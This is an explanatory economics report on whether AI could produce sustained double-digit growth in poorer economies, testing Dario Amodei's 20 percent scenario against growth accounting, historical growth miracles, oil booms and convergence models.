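# Could AI bring sustained double-digit growth to poorer economies?

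## The claim and the arithmetic behind it

Economic growth is the increase in the amount of goods and services a country produces. Economists usually track it with real gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of a year's output adjusted for inflation. In most countries, real GDP rises by a few percent a year. Poor countries can grow faster because their firms can buy machines and copy methods that already exist elsewhere. Economists call this catch-up growth, and many poor countries have had little of it.

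Some people in the AI industry, especially Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, think AI could raise catch-up growth to rates that almost no country has reached. Sustained double-digit growth means real GDP growth averaging at least 10 percent a year for ten years or longer. The poorer economies are those the World Bank classes as low-income or lower-middle-income, from Burundi to India.

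### Amodei's dream scenario

Amodei's October 2024 essay on what could go right with AI, *Machines of Loving Grace*, describes a "dream scenario" in which the developing world's GDP grows by 20 percent a year. He reaches 20 by adding 10 points from AI-enabled economic decisions to 10 from the spread of technologies that AI had helped to develop. For the first, he points to several East Asian economies that grew by about 10 percent a year in the late twentieth century after their planners adopted a few well-chosen policies. He thinks "AI finance ministers and central bankers" could plausibly match or beat that. Medicine is his main example of the second, since a workforce free of malaria, AIDS and parasitic worms produces more. Energy technology, transport drones, building materials and better logistics might then spread through ordinary markets, as mobile phones did in sub-Saharan Africa.

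He estimates that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current GDP per person in 5 to 10 years, and much of the rest of the developing world past the current US level.

The two 10 percent figures may overlap. Much of the East Asian economies' growth came from adopting foreign technology, so the 10 percent precedent for good decisions already includes some growth from the spread of technology. Amodei offers no way to separate the two.

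Amodei's timeline starts only once "powerful AI" exists, which he defines as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and carries out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own. It has no body, but it can direct robots, laboratory equipment and people. Millions of copies run at once, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, so he calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said that nobody had this yet, and his hunch was that it would take one to three years.

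Amodei hedged the 20 percent figure heavily, calling it a goal to aim for and not what happens by default. He was less confident that AI could raise growth than that it could speed up science, because economies are hard to predict and full of human constraints. He doubted that AI could plan an economy, and did not think governments should hand economic policy over to it even if it could. Some governments may not want its advice. Poverty and corruption worsen each other, and he expected any AI-driven plan to run into both corruption and weak institutions.

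He also wrote that automation poses a particular problem for countries that have not yet industrialised, and left it to economists and policymakers to solve. This may be his most serious caveat for poorer economies. Poor countries have usually grown richer through low-wage factory work, and AI that made such labour less valuable would remove that source of growth while adding others. He described himself as hopeful overall but not confident, and as an "informed amateur" in development economics.

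### What he has said since

Amodei has since broadened the claim. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he recalled having suggested that sustained GDP growth of 10 to 20 percent a year may be possible. The sentence no longer mentioned the developing world or used the word "dream". He gave Patel the same range for the economy as a whole, but worried that growth might reach 50 percent in Silicon Valley and places socially connected to it while staying near its current pace elsewhere. He expected that growth would come easily with powerful AI, but that distributing its benefits would be hard.

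Patel then raised what is probably the central theoretical objection. He argued that catch-up growth happens because poor countries have underused labour, to which outsiders can bring capital and know-how, and that this mechanism stops working if AI ends the scarcity of labour everywhere. Amodei answered that philanthropy should play some part but that growth is stronger when it comes from within. He proposed building data centres in Africa and ensuring that some new AI-driven biotech companies start in developing countries, with local people supervising the models. These proposals cover where to put new industries but give investors no reason to choose those places once cheap labour is no longer an attraction.

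The highest growth figure comes from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's remarks at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi on February 19, 2026. Outlook Business's *Benefits of AI to Be Bigger for Global South, India* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI could bring growth of around 10 percent to rich countries, and that India is one of the few places where "I wonder could there be 20 or 25 per cent growth". He also said that this "sounds absurd". Business Today's headline, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts India's 25% growth with AI* (2026), presented his speculation as a prediction.

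The World Bank (2026) made a similar-sounding claim when it announced its *World Development Report 2026* in August. It said that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided that governments quickly close gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions. This is a slogan rather than a growth forecast, but it is easy to mistake for one. Fitting a century of 2 percent growth into ten years would take growth of 22 percent a year, which is almost exactly Amodei's number.

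But the phrase is about expert services. Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* quotes the report's sentence, which describes extending costly medical, legal, educational and agricultural services to billions of people who lack them. Polity's summary, *World Development Report 2026* (2026), also includes help for small businesses. A country could give every village access to competent medical diagnosis within ten years and still grow at 5 percent. The Bank also expects AI to raise growth, but it has published separate scenarios for that.

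### How long the climb takes

Amodei states his 20 percent as GDP growth but gives the levels that growth would reach as GDP per person, so the 20 percent could refer to either total GDP or GDP per person. If total GDP grows by 20 percent while the population grows by 2.5 percent, roughly the present pace in sub-Saharan Africa, output per person grows by 17.1 percent (1.20 divided by 1.025).

The second distinction is between market exchange rates and purchasing power parity (PPP), a way of comparing incomes that corrects for lower prices in poorer countries. A haircut or a month's rent costs far less in Nairobi than in New York, so converting a Nairobi income to dollars at market rates understates what it can buy locally.

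Amodei gives GDP per person as about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. The African figure is at market rates, and on the same basis China's is about $13,000, or 6.5 times the African figure. If his 20 percent growth rate is per person, sub-Saharan Africa would reach China's level in just over ten years, so the upper end of his range barely works. The lower end doesn't work, because five years at 20 percent would raise $2,000 only to about $5,000. Reaching $13,000 in five years would need growth of 45 percent a year.

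The income gap is smaller at purchasing power parity (PPP) than at market exchange rates. On the World Bank's PPP series, income per person in 2024 was roughly $5,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $27,000 in China, a 5.4-fold difference.

| Growth per year | Years to China's present level, market rates | Years to China's present level, PPP |
|---|---|---|
| 20% per person | 10.3 | 9.2 |
| 20% total, population growing 2.5% | 11.9 | 10.7 |
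| 10% per person | 19.6 | 17.7 |
| 10% total, population growing 2.5% | 26.5 | 23.9 |

The PPP incomes are round numbers, but a 10 percent error in either one would change the time needed to close the gap by only about half a year at 20 percent growth and a year at 10 percent growth. Closing the gap in five years would still take growth of 40 percent a year.

Whether a country reaches Amodei's other target, the US level, depends much more on how income is measured. Ten years of 20 percent growth per person multiplies income by 6.2, so at market rates a country ends above $75,000 only if it starts above roughly $12,000. China is at about that level, but poorer economies are far below it. The World Bank's ceiling for the lower-middle-income group is about $4,500 (strictly, of national income per person), and a country starting there would finish the decade near $28,000. The claim looks better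 in PPP terms. India's income was about $11,000 per person in 2024 and that of the United States about $86,000, so at 20 percent growth India would pass that US level in a little over eleven years.

"Today's" matters because rich countries will grow too. Suppose they grow by 10 percent a year, as Amodei speculated in Delhi, and sub-Saharan Africa grows by 20 percent, both per person. In ten years, the region's income per person would rise from just under 3 percent of the US level to a little over 6 percent at market exchange rates. That income would be about six times what it is now, but the gap with the US in dollars would have more than doubled. This agrees with Amodei's remark that those who are behind will not fully catch up, at least in the first few years.

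### What has to grow

Compounding shows how fast an economy must grow, but not what would make it do so. For that, economists use growth accounting, which splits output growth into the contributions of its inputs:

output growth = TFP growth + (capital share × capital growth) + (labour share × labour growth)

Capital means machines, buildings, roads and other equipment. Labour means workers, adjusted for skill in more careful versions. The capital share is the fraction of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and the labour share is the rest, which goes to workers. The shares serve as weights because, in a competitive market, an input earns roughly what it adds to output. If capital earns 40 percent of income, 1 percent more capital yields about 0.4 percent more output.

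Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that measured capital, labour and skill do not explain. Because economists calculate it as a remainder, it includes measurement error and the effects of good or bad policy as well as better technology and management.

In a country with a capital share of 0.4, a labour share of 0.6 and a workforce growing by 2.5 percent a year, labour contributes 1.5 points of growth. For total GDP to grow by 20 percent, capital and TFP must supply the other 18.5 points. If the capital stock also grows by 20 percent a year, it contributes 8 points and leaves 10.5 for TFP. (The identity is exact only for small changes. With compounding, the required TFP growth is 9.9 percent.) TFP growth of 1 percent a year is respectable for a rich country.

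Investment could not easily contribute more of the growth. If TFP grew by 2 percent a year, the capital stock would have to grow by more than 40 percent a year. Even growth of 20 percent a year would make it six times as large within the decade, so the country would need about six times the generating capacity, factory floor and port space, unless AI let it get much more out of each.

The threshold for double-digit growth is much lower. If total GDP and capital both grow by 10 percent a year, capital contributes 4 percentage points and labour still contributes 1.5, so TFP has to rise by about 4.5 percent a year. That is hard, but far less difficult than raising it by 10 percent a year.

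Amodei's two 10-point contributions, from new technology and better policy, do not correspond to these terms. New technology raises TFP, but much of it is built into equipment that somebody has to buy, and that part counts as capital. Better policy can raise TFP by moving workers and money to where they produce more, and it can also raise investment. Amodei does not list capital separately, though in the example it has to supply 8 of the 20 points.

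### Where growth stands now

Current growth is far below any of these rates. The IMF's July 2026 forecast has total GDP in emerging and developing economies growing by 3.8 percent in 2026 and 4.5 percent in 2027, according to Newsquawk's *IMF lowers 2026 global growth forecast*. That group includes more than the poorer economies, such as China, which is forecast to grow by 4.6 percent in 2026. The forecast for India, the largest poorer economy and the one Amodei singled out, is 6.4 percent. The World Bank's June forecast for emerging and developing economies was slightly lower than the IMF's, at 3.6 percent, with the slowest growth in income per person since the pandemic, according to Axios's *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026).

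AI is already raising growth a little, though hardly in the poorest countries. The IMF found in its *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* that demand for AI was lifting economies in the global technology supply chain, while the war in the Middle East weighed on energy importers and vulnerable economies. Nearly half of developing economies have not narrowed their income gap with the richest since 2019, according to the World Bank's *Three trends that could unlock a golden decade for developing economies*.

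As a group, low-income countries tend to have faster total GDP growth than the developing-country average, partly because their populations grow faster. In January 2026, the World Bank forecast that their GDP would grow about 5.6 percent a year over 2026 and 2027, but it has since lowered its global outlook. At that rate, a country with $2,000 per person and a population growing by 2.5 percent a year would reach China's present income in about 63 years. At 3.8 percent, it would take about 150 years.

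## What past growth miracles achieved

At current rates, most poor countries are decades away from China's income, but a few economies have grown much faster for a generation or more. The best-known list of them is in the Commission on Growth and Development's *The Growth Report* (2008), which identified 13 economies whose total GDP had grown by an average of at least 7 percent a year for 25 years or longer since 1950: Botswana, Brazil, China, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Japan, South Korea, Malaysia, Malta, Oman, Singapore, Taiwan and Thailand.

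At 7 percent, an economy nearly doubles in size every decade. Six of the 13 (Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Malta, Singapore and Taiwan) kept growing until they were rich, while several others slowed long before that. Growth per person was below 7 percent over the long run because populations grew too. According to the report, South Korea's income per person rose from $1,100 in 1960 to $13,200 in 2005, after inflation, which works out at 5.7 percent a year. The same calculation gives 6.2 percent for Taiwan from 1965 and 6.6 percent for Singapore from 1967.

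The Commission on Growth and Development found that the 13 economies shared five features. They sold to the world market and imported its know-how. They kept inflation and public debt under control, though South Korea had double-digit inflation for most of the 1970s. They saved and invested heavily, with China saving more than a third of its national income every year for 25 years. They let markets move workers and money between industries. They also had capable governments that stayed committed to growth for decades.

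These features are a weak guide to what causes fast growth, because the commission looked for them only among the successes. Countries that saved heavily and had committed governments but grew slowly aren't in the sample, so it can't show how often the same approach failed. The commission said that no formula for fast growth exists.

### Ten percent for ten years

Seven percent is also well short of double digits. The table lists the main economies that meet the stricter test of 10 percent growth for ten years, using a favourable run of years for each. The figures are approximate and come from World Bank series, with national statistics for Japan and Taiwan.

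| Economy | Years | Total GDP growth per year | Growth per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1960–69 | about 10% | about 9% |
| Taiwan | 1964–73 | about 11% | 8–9% |
| Singapore | 1965–74 | about 11% | about 9% |
| South Korea | 1969–78 and 1982–91 | 10–11% | about 9% |
| China | 1982–2011 | just over 10% | about 9% |
| Ethiopia | 2004–14 | about 11% | about 8% |
| Botswana | 1965–80 | about 14% | about 10% |
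| Azerbaijan | 2001–10 | about 15% | 13–14% |

Botswana, which had diamonds, and Azerbaijan, which had oil and gas, both sustained double-digit growth, as did Oman and several other oil exporters. Myanmar's military government reported double-digit growth for most of the 2000s, but few outside economists believed it. Hong Kong, Malaysia and Thailand each averaged a little over 9 percent a year in their best decade.

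Ethiopia is probably the closest precedent for today's low-income countries. It grew without an oil boom, while its government spent heavily on roads, dams and farming. Some economists doubt its official figures. Its growth slowed in the late 2010s, before civil war began in 2020.

Amodei's "about 10 percent" is therefore a fair description of East Asia's total GDP growth over one good decade, or over three in China's case. It is too high for growth per person, which was usually 8 or 9 percent even in the best years. The economists Pritchett and Summers (2014) put China's growth per person at 9.74 percent a year from 2000 to 2010 in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*. On official figures, China just about reached 10 percent per person in its best decade, 2002 to 2011. This difference matters because Amodei's targets are levels of income per person. At 9 percent growth per person a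 year, sub-Saharan Africa would take almost 22 years to reach China's present income per person at market exchange rates.

South Korea's place in the table depends on the edition of the data. Pritchett and Summers show growth of 8.4 percent per person for 1982 to 1991, which implies total growth of about 9.5 percent. South Korea's central bank later revised its historical figures upwards, to above 10 percent for the same years.

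China's record is more disputed. Statisticians must subtract inflation to calculate real growth, and Chinese firms long made that adjustment themselves by reporting their output at "constant prices". In *Gold into Base Metals* (2003), the economist Alwyn Young argued that firms understated inflation, which added about 2.5 percentage points a year to measured growth outside farming between 1978 and 1998. Angus Maddison and Harry Wu also rebuilt the accounts and estimated growth at a little under 8 percent a year from 1978 to 2003, compared with an official figure above 9. By contrast, Hunter Clark, Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin compared the accounts with satellite images of lights at night and concluded that recent official growth figures may be too low. If Maddison and Wu are right, China's growth over those 25 years was still extraordinary, but not double-digit.

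### Where the growth came from

Young also produced the most influential growth accounting for East Asia, *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1995). He measured how much capital and labour Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan had added between 1966 and about 1990, and found that very little of their growth was left over as TFP. South Korea's output outside farming grew by 10.3 percent a year. Capital contributed about 4.1 points of that, labour (including better schooling) 4.5 points, and TFP only 1.7. He put TFP growth at 2 to 3 percent a year in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and at 0.2 percent in Singapore.

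Paul Krugman brought these results to a wider public in his 1994 essay *The Myth of Asia's Miracle*. Singapore had raised the share of its people in work from 27 to 51 percent and its investment from 11 to more than 40 percent of output. In 1966, more than half of its workers had no formal education, and by 1990 two-thirds had finished secondary school. Krugman argued that a country can make each of these changes only once, so Singapore could not double the working share of its population again.

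One of the two main replies to Young came from Chang-Tai Hsieh (2002), who checked Young's results against the return on capital. If Singapore had accumulated capital with almost no gain in productivity, each extra machine should have earned less than the one before, and the return on capital should have fallen steeply. Hsieh found that it stayed roughly constant. His estimates of TFP growth were more than 2 percentage points higher than Young's for Singapore and about 1 point higher for Taiwan, but similar for South Korea and Hong Kong.

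Peter Klenow and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare (1997) argued more generally that higher productivity makes investment more profitable, so some of the growth attributed to capital in the accounts is an effect of TFP. Dividing TFP growth by labour's share of income adjusts for this. With a labour share of about 0.7, South Korea's 1.7 points of TFP growth become roughly 2.5, which is still only a quarter of its growth.

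Hsieh's evidence on Singapore seems strong, and TFP probably mattered more than Young thought. But on either set of estimates, none of the four economies had TFP growth of 4.5 percent a year, the rate needed for 10 percent growth in the previous section's growth-accounting example. They didn't need it because their labour input grew so fast. In that example, labour contributed only 1.5 points because the workforce grew with the population and its skills stayed the same. A country that repeated South Korea's 4.5 points from labour would need TFP growth of only about 1.5 percent for the same 10 percent growth.

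Much of that labour came from farms. Farms employed 40 percent of Malaysia's workers in 1975 but only about 15 percent by 2000, the Commission on Growth and Development reports, so roughly one worker in a hundred left farming each year. Suppose that a worker produces three times as much in a factory or shop as on a farm. With 40 percent of workers still farming, moving one in a hundred raises national output by about 0.9 percent. No one has to invent anything, and the gain recurs every year until few farm workers are left. (Young's South Korean and Taiwanese figures leave out farming, so these workers appear in them as extra labour. In accounts for the whole economy, much of the gain would appear as TFP.)

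Many poorer economies still have this reserve of farm workers and much room to improve schooling. So the East Asian route to double-digit growth may remain open to them, provided that factories and offices still emerge to employ these workers. AI could help by raising TFP, or hurt by doing the work that former farmers would have moved into.

### Growth from oil

Some countries have grown even faster than Amodei's 20 percent with almost none of this. One is Guyana, a South American country of about 800,000 people, which began pumping oil at the end of 2019.

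| Year | Total GDP growth | Growth outside oil |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 43% | negative |
| 2021 | 20.1% | 4.6% |
| 2022 | 63.3% | 11.5% |
| 2023 | 33.8% | 12.3% |
| 2024 | 43.6% | 13.1% |
| 2025 | 19.3% | 14.3% |
| 2026 | 23.7% (forecast) | 10.1% (first half) |

The World Bank's *Guyana* (2024) gives the figures for 2021 to 2023, and News Room's *BUDGET 2026* (2026) reports the government's figures for 2024 and 2025. Kaieteur News' *Guyana economy projected to grow 23.7% in 2026* (2026) reports the World Bank's forecast for 2026. The half-year figure is from Guyana's president, who put total growth for the same six months at 33.3 percent, according to Kaieteur News' *Pres. Ali touts 33.3% half-year growth* (2026).

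Guyana's output in 2025 was about four and a half times its 2020 level. Even if it did not grow at all from then until 2030, its growth would average 16 percent a year over the decade. Its GDP per person, adjusted for local prices, has now passed that of the United States (Aris 2026, *Guyana's oil boom has lifted it past the US*). The World Bank moved Guyana into the high-income group in 2023, so it no longer counts as a poorer economy in this report.

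The rest of the economy has also done well, helped by oil money. The IMF's *Guyana 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025) shows that government capital spending equaled 36 percent of non-oil GDP in 2024, and oil revenue funds much of it. Construction has been one of the main sources of non-oil growth. The IMF expects non-oil growth to average about 7 percent over the medium term, according to Ignite News' *No clear overheating or competitiveness pressures in Guyana’s economy, IMF says* (2026). That is roughly 3 percentage points above the average for the decade before oil, and very good by most countries' standards. It is also a better measure of the boom's effect on the wider economy than the headline growth rate.

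Guyana's exports are still mostly crude oil. In the first half of 2026, crude oil earned $15 billion and all other exports earned $1.146 billion, according to central bank figures reported in Kaieteur News' *Nine non-oil sectors record declines as crude oil earns US$15B* (2026).

It is hard to tell how much Guyana's households have gained. In April 2026 the World Bank listed no recent poverty rate for the country. Opposition politicians say that 58 percent of people are poor, but the finance minister replied that this figure rests on data from 2016 to 2018, before the oil boom, according to the Department of Public Information's *Min Singh slams ‘misleading claims’ on poverty levels during budget debates*. Village Voice News' *Guyana’s Poverty Data Has Not Been Updated Since 2021* (2025) dates the last figures to 2021. On either account, nobody has published a household survey that would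 settle the matter. The IMF reports strong wage growth, so some of the oil money is probably reaching workers.

GDP per person doesn't measure how much residents receive, because it counts everything produced in the country, whoever earns the income from it. Much of the oil income goes to foreign companies, which take their profits home, and the government saves part of its share in a fund abroad.

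Equatorial Guinea is the more discouraging case. After large offshore oil discoveries in the mid-1990s, this small central African country's economy grew by an average of well over 10 percent a year for more than a decade, and its GDP per person reached the level of some European countries. Yet a 2006 national survey found that about three-quarters of its people lived in poverty. Oil output then declined, and the economy has shrunk in most years since 2013.

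Few countries could copy either case. Guyana has more than 11 billion barrels of oil, or over 13,000 per person, while Nigeria has about 160 per person. The two cases show that one very productive industry with few workers and foreign owners can raise GDP by 20 percent a year or more, but that such growth is a poor guide to ordinary incomes. A cluster of foreign-owned data centres in a small African country would raise GDP in much the same way, though on a smaller scale.

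### How long fast growth lasts

Fast growth seldom lasts. Pritchett and Summers calculated growth per person in up to 142 countries for each decade from the 1950s to the 2000s, and tested how well growth in one decade predicted growth in the next. The correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.36, where 1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none, and the lowest was between the 1990s and the 2000s. Between the 1970s and the 2000s, the correlation was almost exactly zero.

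This pattern is an example of regression to the mean, in which extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. World growth per person has averaged about 2 percent a year, and a country that grows faster than that in one decade can expect to keep roughly 30 percent of the difference in the next. If it grows by 10 percent a year, 8 points above the average, the best simple forecast for the following decade is 2 + (0.3 × 8), or 4.4 percent a year.

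Geography, culture and institutions change slowly, so they cannot easily explain growth rates that change quickly. Pritchett and Summers suggest that these features affect how rich a country is more than how fast it grows over a decade or two. A country may therefore need to keep improving its policies to keep growing fast.

They also studied how very rapid growth ends, using a dataset that divides each country's history into episodes of at least eight years. In 28 of these episodes, growth exceeded 6 percent per person. The median one lasted nine years, only one year more than the minimum. Median growth in the next episode was 2.1 percent, close to the world average. Only two of the 28 ended with growth accelerating further, in South Korea in 1982 and in China in 1991.

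The nine-year median is probably somewhat too low, because seven of the episodes were still running when the data ended in 2010. But the eight-year minimum leaves out shorter bursts, which raises the median. China had the longest run above 6 percent, at more than 32 years, followed by Taiwan at 32 and South Korea at 29.

None of the 28 reached 10 percent annual growth per person. The fastest was Trinidad and Tobago, a gas exporter, at 9.8 percent from 2002. Gabon, an oil exporter, averaged 9.3 percent from 1968 to 1976 and then shrank by 2.7 percent a year. Equatorial Guinea would have ranked first, but the main calculations exclude it as a small country and a "massive outlier". They also exclude the former Soviet states, including Azerbaijan and its boom, for lack of data.

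Brazil's rapid growth ended abruptly. Income per person grew by 5.2 percent a year from 1967 to 1980, then hardly at all for the next 22 years. The Commission on Growth and Development traces the slowdown to the oil shock of 1973, after which the government borrowed large sums to build up heavy industry behind trade barriers. When US interest rates jumped after 1979, Brazil fell into a debt and inflation crisis that lasted more than a decade. Pritchett and Summers note that in 1980 nobody was predicting such a collapse.

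Their most famous use of these results was a forecast for China. They estimated how growth had depended on past growth and starting income across all countries, then applied the equation to China's figures. It gave growth of 3.9 percent a year per person for the two decades after 2013, with a standard error of 1.6 points. Continued growth of 7 percent would therefore have been about two standard errors above the forecast, and 9 percent about three. The same equation gave 3 percent for India. Official bodies were far more optimistic at the time. The OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, expected 6.6 percent for China and 6.7 percent for India from 2011 to 2030.

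The forecast that China's growth per person would average 3.9 percent a year from 2013 to 2033 will probably prove too low. China's official figures imply growth of about 5.5 percent a year per person from 2013 to 2025, so growth would have to drop to about 1.5 percent a year until 2033 to bring the average down to 3.9 percent. A second version of the calculation, which moved forward one decade at a time, was more accurate. It predicted 5.0 percent a year for China from 2013 to 2023, and the outcome was about 5.6 percent. It predicted 4.2 percent for India, which grew about 5 percent a year despite a deep recession in 2020.

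Over that decade, China and India each grew less than a percentage point a year faster than the regression predicted. Both grew more slowly than they had in the 2000s, China by about 4 points and India by 1. Assuming regression to the mean therefore gave a much more accurate forecast for China than assuming no change, but only a slightly more accurate one for India. Forecasters with local knowledge could sometimes do better still. In October 2013, the IMF expected China's GDP per person to grow by about 6.5 percent a year from 2014 to 2018, which was almost exactly right.

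### How accelerations begin

Countries have started growing fast much more often than they have sustained that growth. In *Growth Accelerations* (2005), Ricardo Hausmann, Lant Pritchett and Dani Rodrik found more than 80 episodes since the 1950s in which a country's growth per person rose sharply and stayed high for at least eight years. Many were in countries not usually considered growth miracles.

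Accelerations tended to come with more investment, more trade and a cheaper currency. Changes of political regime and economic reforms both made them more likely. Reforms were linked in particular to accelerations that lasted, while those that followed a windfall, such as a rise in export prices, tended to fade. But these factors explained little about when accelerations began. Most began without a major reform, and most reforms didn't produce an acceleration.

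This could mean that luck and unmeasured local conditions matter so much that no adviser, human or AI, could start an acceleration on purpose. It could also mean that the right reform differs from country to country, so averages across countries don't show what a well-chosen reform could do. The first 10 percentage points of growth in Amodei's scenario, which come from AI-enabled economic decisions, depend on something like the second explanation. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, because its broad measure of reform doesn't separate well-chosen reforms from badly chosen ones.

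### Whether AI makes the record irrelevant

One objection is that none of these countries had powerful AI, so we can't use their history to predict what countries that have it will do. The record partly supports this objection. According to the Commission on Growth and Development, growth of 7 percent a year over 25 years was unknown before the second half of the twentieth century and became possible only as the world economy opened up. An economist in 1949 who relied on past cases would have put the chance of such growth near zero, but 13 economies went on to achieve it. Sceptics then explained away each success in turn, attributing Japan's growth to recovery from the war, that of Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan to their small size, and China's to its large size.

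But computers, container shipping, high-yield crops, mobile phones and the internet all spread during these decades, and poor countries could adopt them without inventing them. These technologies surely raised incomes but didn't make double-digit growth common. China came closest to making it routine, and did so largely by building factories and roads and moving workers off farms. To make such growth common, AI would have to differ in kind from these earlier technologies, perhaps by supplying the skills and decisions they needed from people, which is roughly what Amodei claims for it.

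Past growth is best used to set a starting probability. Excluding countries that depended on oil or minerals, the table of double-digit runs contains about nine separate decades in which total GDP grew at 10 percent or more a year, three of them in China. Countries with usable data account for something like 750 decades since 1950, so a given country's starting chance of growing that fast over a given decade is roughly 1 in 100. The chance is lower for growth per person, and there is no precedent for sustaining 20 percent a year without oil or a comparable windfall.

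A starting chance of 1 in 100 doesn't rule out sustained double-digit growth, but raising it to 50% would take evidence about AI that is roughly a hundred times more likely if AI brings such growth than if it doesn't. Impressive AI models alone are not evidence that strong, because they would exist in either case. Measured gains in the output of firms and farms in poor countries would be much stronger evidence.

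## How fast poorer economies catch up

Counting past cases gives a starting probability of double-digit growth, but it doesn't explain why most poor countries catch up slowly, if at all. The standard theory of catch-up growth is a model the economist Robert Solow published in 1956. In this model, a country grows faster the further its income is below its steady state, the income path it is heading towards given its saving, skills, institutions and technology.

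### The Solow model

The model assumes diminishing returns to capital. A tailor's first sewing machine raises output a lot, but a tenth adds very little unless the tailor also hires more people or finds better methods. With a capital share of one third, doubling a country's capital and changing nothing else raises its output by only 26 percent.

Suppose that each year 6 percent of a country's capital wears out (depreciation), its workforce grows by 2 percent, and better technology makes each worker 2 percent more effective. The country must then invest the equivalent of 10 percent of its capital stock every year just to replace what wears out and keep up with its larger, more effective workforce. If it invests 20 percent of its output, it can maintain capital worth at most two years' output. Once it reaches this steady state, output per worker grows only as fast as technology, at 2 percent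 a year.

A country with less capital grows faster. If its capital is worth one year's output, investing 20 percent of output adds 20 percent to the capital stock, or 14 percent after depreciation, and output per worker grows by 5.3 percent. As capital builds up, each year's investment becomes smaller relative to the stock, and growth falls towards 2 percent.

McQuinn and Whelan (2006), in *Conditional Convergence Revisited*, derive the speed of this process from the ratio of capital to output:

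growth of the ratio = (1 − capital share) × (investment share ÷ ratio − population growth − technology growth − depreciation)

The factor (1 − capital share) appears because extra capital also raises output, which offsets part of the rise in the ratio. In the steady state the second bracket is zero. Near it, the ratio closes a roughly constant fraction of its remaining gap each year, and so does output per worker:

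growth of output per worker = g + λ × ln(steady-state income ÷ current income)

λ = (1 − capital share) × (population growth + technology growth + depreciation)

Here g is technology growth, λ (lambda) is the speed of convergence, and ln is the natural logarithm, which is about 0.7 for a twofold gap and 2.3 for a tenfold one. The speed of convergence does not depend on the investment share. A country that invests more raises its steady state and so grows faster for a while, but it does not close a given gap any sooner.

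### Why estimates of the speed differ

Using averages for 96 countries, McQuinn and Whelan put the model's λ at 6.3 percent a year, which would close half of a gap in 11 years. The first statistical estimates were much lower. In *Convergence* (1992), Barro and Sala-i-Martin compared the growth of 47 US states and territories between 1880 and 1988 with their starting incomes. States suited the test because their similar technology and tastes probably give them similar steady states. They estimated a speed of 1.75 percent a year, and most of their other estimates were also near 2 percent. At 2 percent, half of a gap takes 35 years to close. They could reconcile these estimates with the theory only by assuming a capital share of around 0.8, more than twice the usual figure.

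Mankiw, Romer and Weil (1992), in *A Contribution to the Empirics of Economic Growth*, offered a reason for such a high share, which is that skills are a form of capital too. People give up income to acquire them and earn a return afterwards. The US minimum wage, roughly the pay of a worker without skills, had averaged 30 to 50 percent of the manufacturing wage, so skills probably accounted for 50 to 70 percent of what workers earned. In their main example, physical capital and skills each receive a third of national income. With population growth, technology growth and depreciation adding up to 6 percent, λ is then (1 − 1/3 − 1/3) × 6, or 2 percent. Without skills it would be 4 percent. (The textbook figure above is higher still mainly because McQuinn and Whelan assume faster depreciation.)

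They then tested this on growth from 1960 to 1985, measuring investment in skills by the share of the working-age population in secondary school. The table gives the estimated λ. A negative λ means that poorer countries were falling further behind.

| Sample | Nothing held equal | Equal investment and population growth | Equal schooling as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 countries without large oil sectors | −0.4% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
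| 75 of these, without tiny countries or very poor data | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| 22 OECD members | 1.7% | 1.7% | 2.0% |

In the two larger samples, poor countries did not catch up on average. But they tended to grow faster than richer countries with similar investment, population growth and schooling, a pattern called conditional convergence.

McQuinn and Whelan argue that such regressions understate the speed because they leave out lasting differences in productivity between countries. More productive countries start richer but have higher steady states, so their growth slows less than their income would suggest. This biases the estimate of λ towards zero. When they instead measured how quickly each country's capital-output ratio approached its steady state between 1960 and 2000, they got about 7 percent.

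The two estimates are compatible because they describe different gaps. The 7 percent estimate is for how fast capital adjusts to whatever technology a country has. But a shortage of capital relative to output explains little of the gap in output per worker between a poor country and the United States. With a capital share of one third, doubling the ratio of capital to output raises output per worker by 41 percent, so raising it 37-fold would take a ratio nearly 1,400 times as high. Most of the gap has to close through better technology, skills and institutions, and 2 percent is probably the better guide to how fast that happens.

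### What AI would have to change

Suppose that g and λ are both 2 percent, and that AI suddenly raised a country's steady-state income to 37 times its present income. That is about the ratio of US income to sub-Saharan Africa's at market exchange rates. The natural logarithm of 37 is 3.6, so income per person would at first grow by 2 + (2 × 3.6), or 9.2 percent a year. After ten years the gap would have narrowed and growth would have fallen to 7.9 percent.

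If the population grew by 2.5 percent a year, total GDP would grow by more than 10 percent a year throughout the decade, but GDP per person would not grow that fast in any year. At purchasing power parity, the income gap with the US is about 17-fold, and GDP per person would start out growing at 7.7 percent a year. Both figures assume that a poor country immediately gains everything it needs to reach a US income, and that only the catching up takes time.

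For income per person to grow 20 percent a year, its steady-state level would have to be about 8,100 times its current level, because the natural logarithm of that ratio has to be 9. Even at market exchange rates, US income per person is only a few hundred times Burundi's. To sustain 20 percent growth, the steady state would also have to rise by 20 percent a year, because otherwise the gap would shrink.

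The required gap depends heavily on λ. The table shows what multiple of current income steady-state income must be for growth per person to reach a given rate.

| Growth per person | λ = 2% | λ = 4% | λ = 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55 | 7 | 4 |
| 20% | 8,100 | 90 | 20 |

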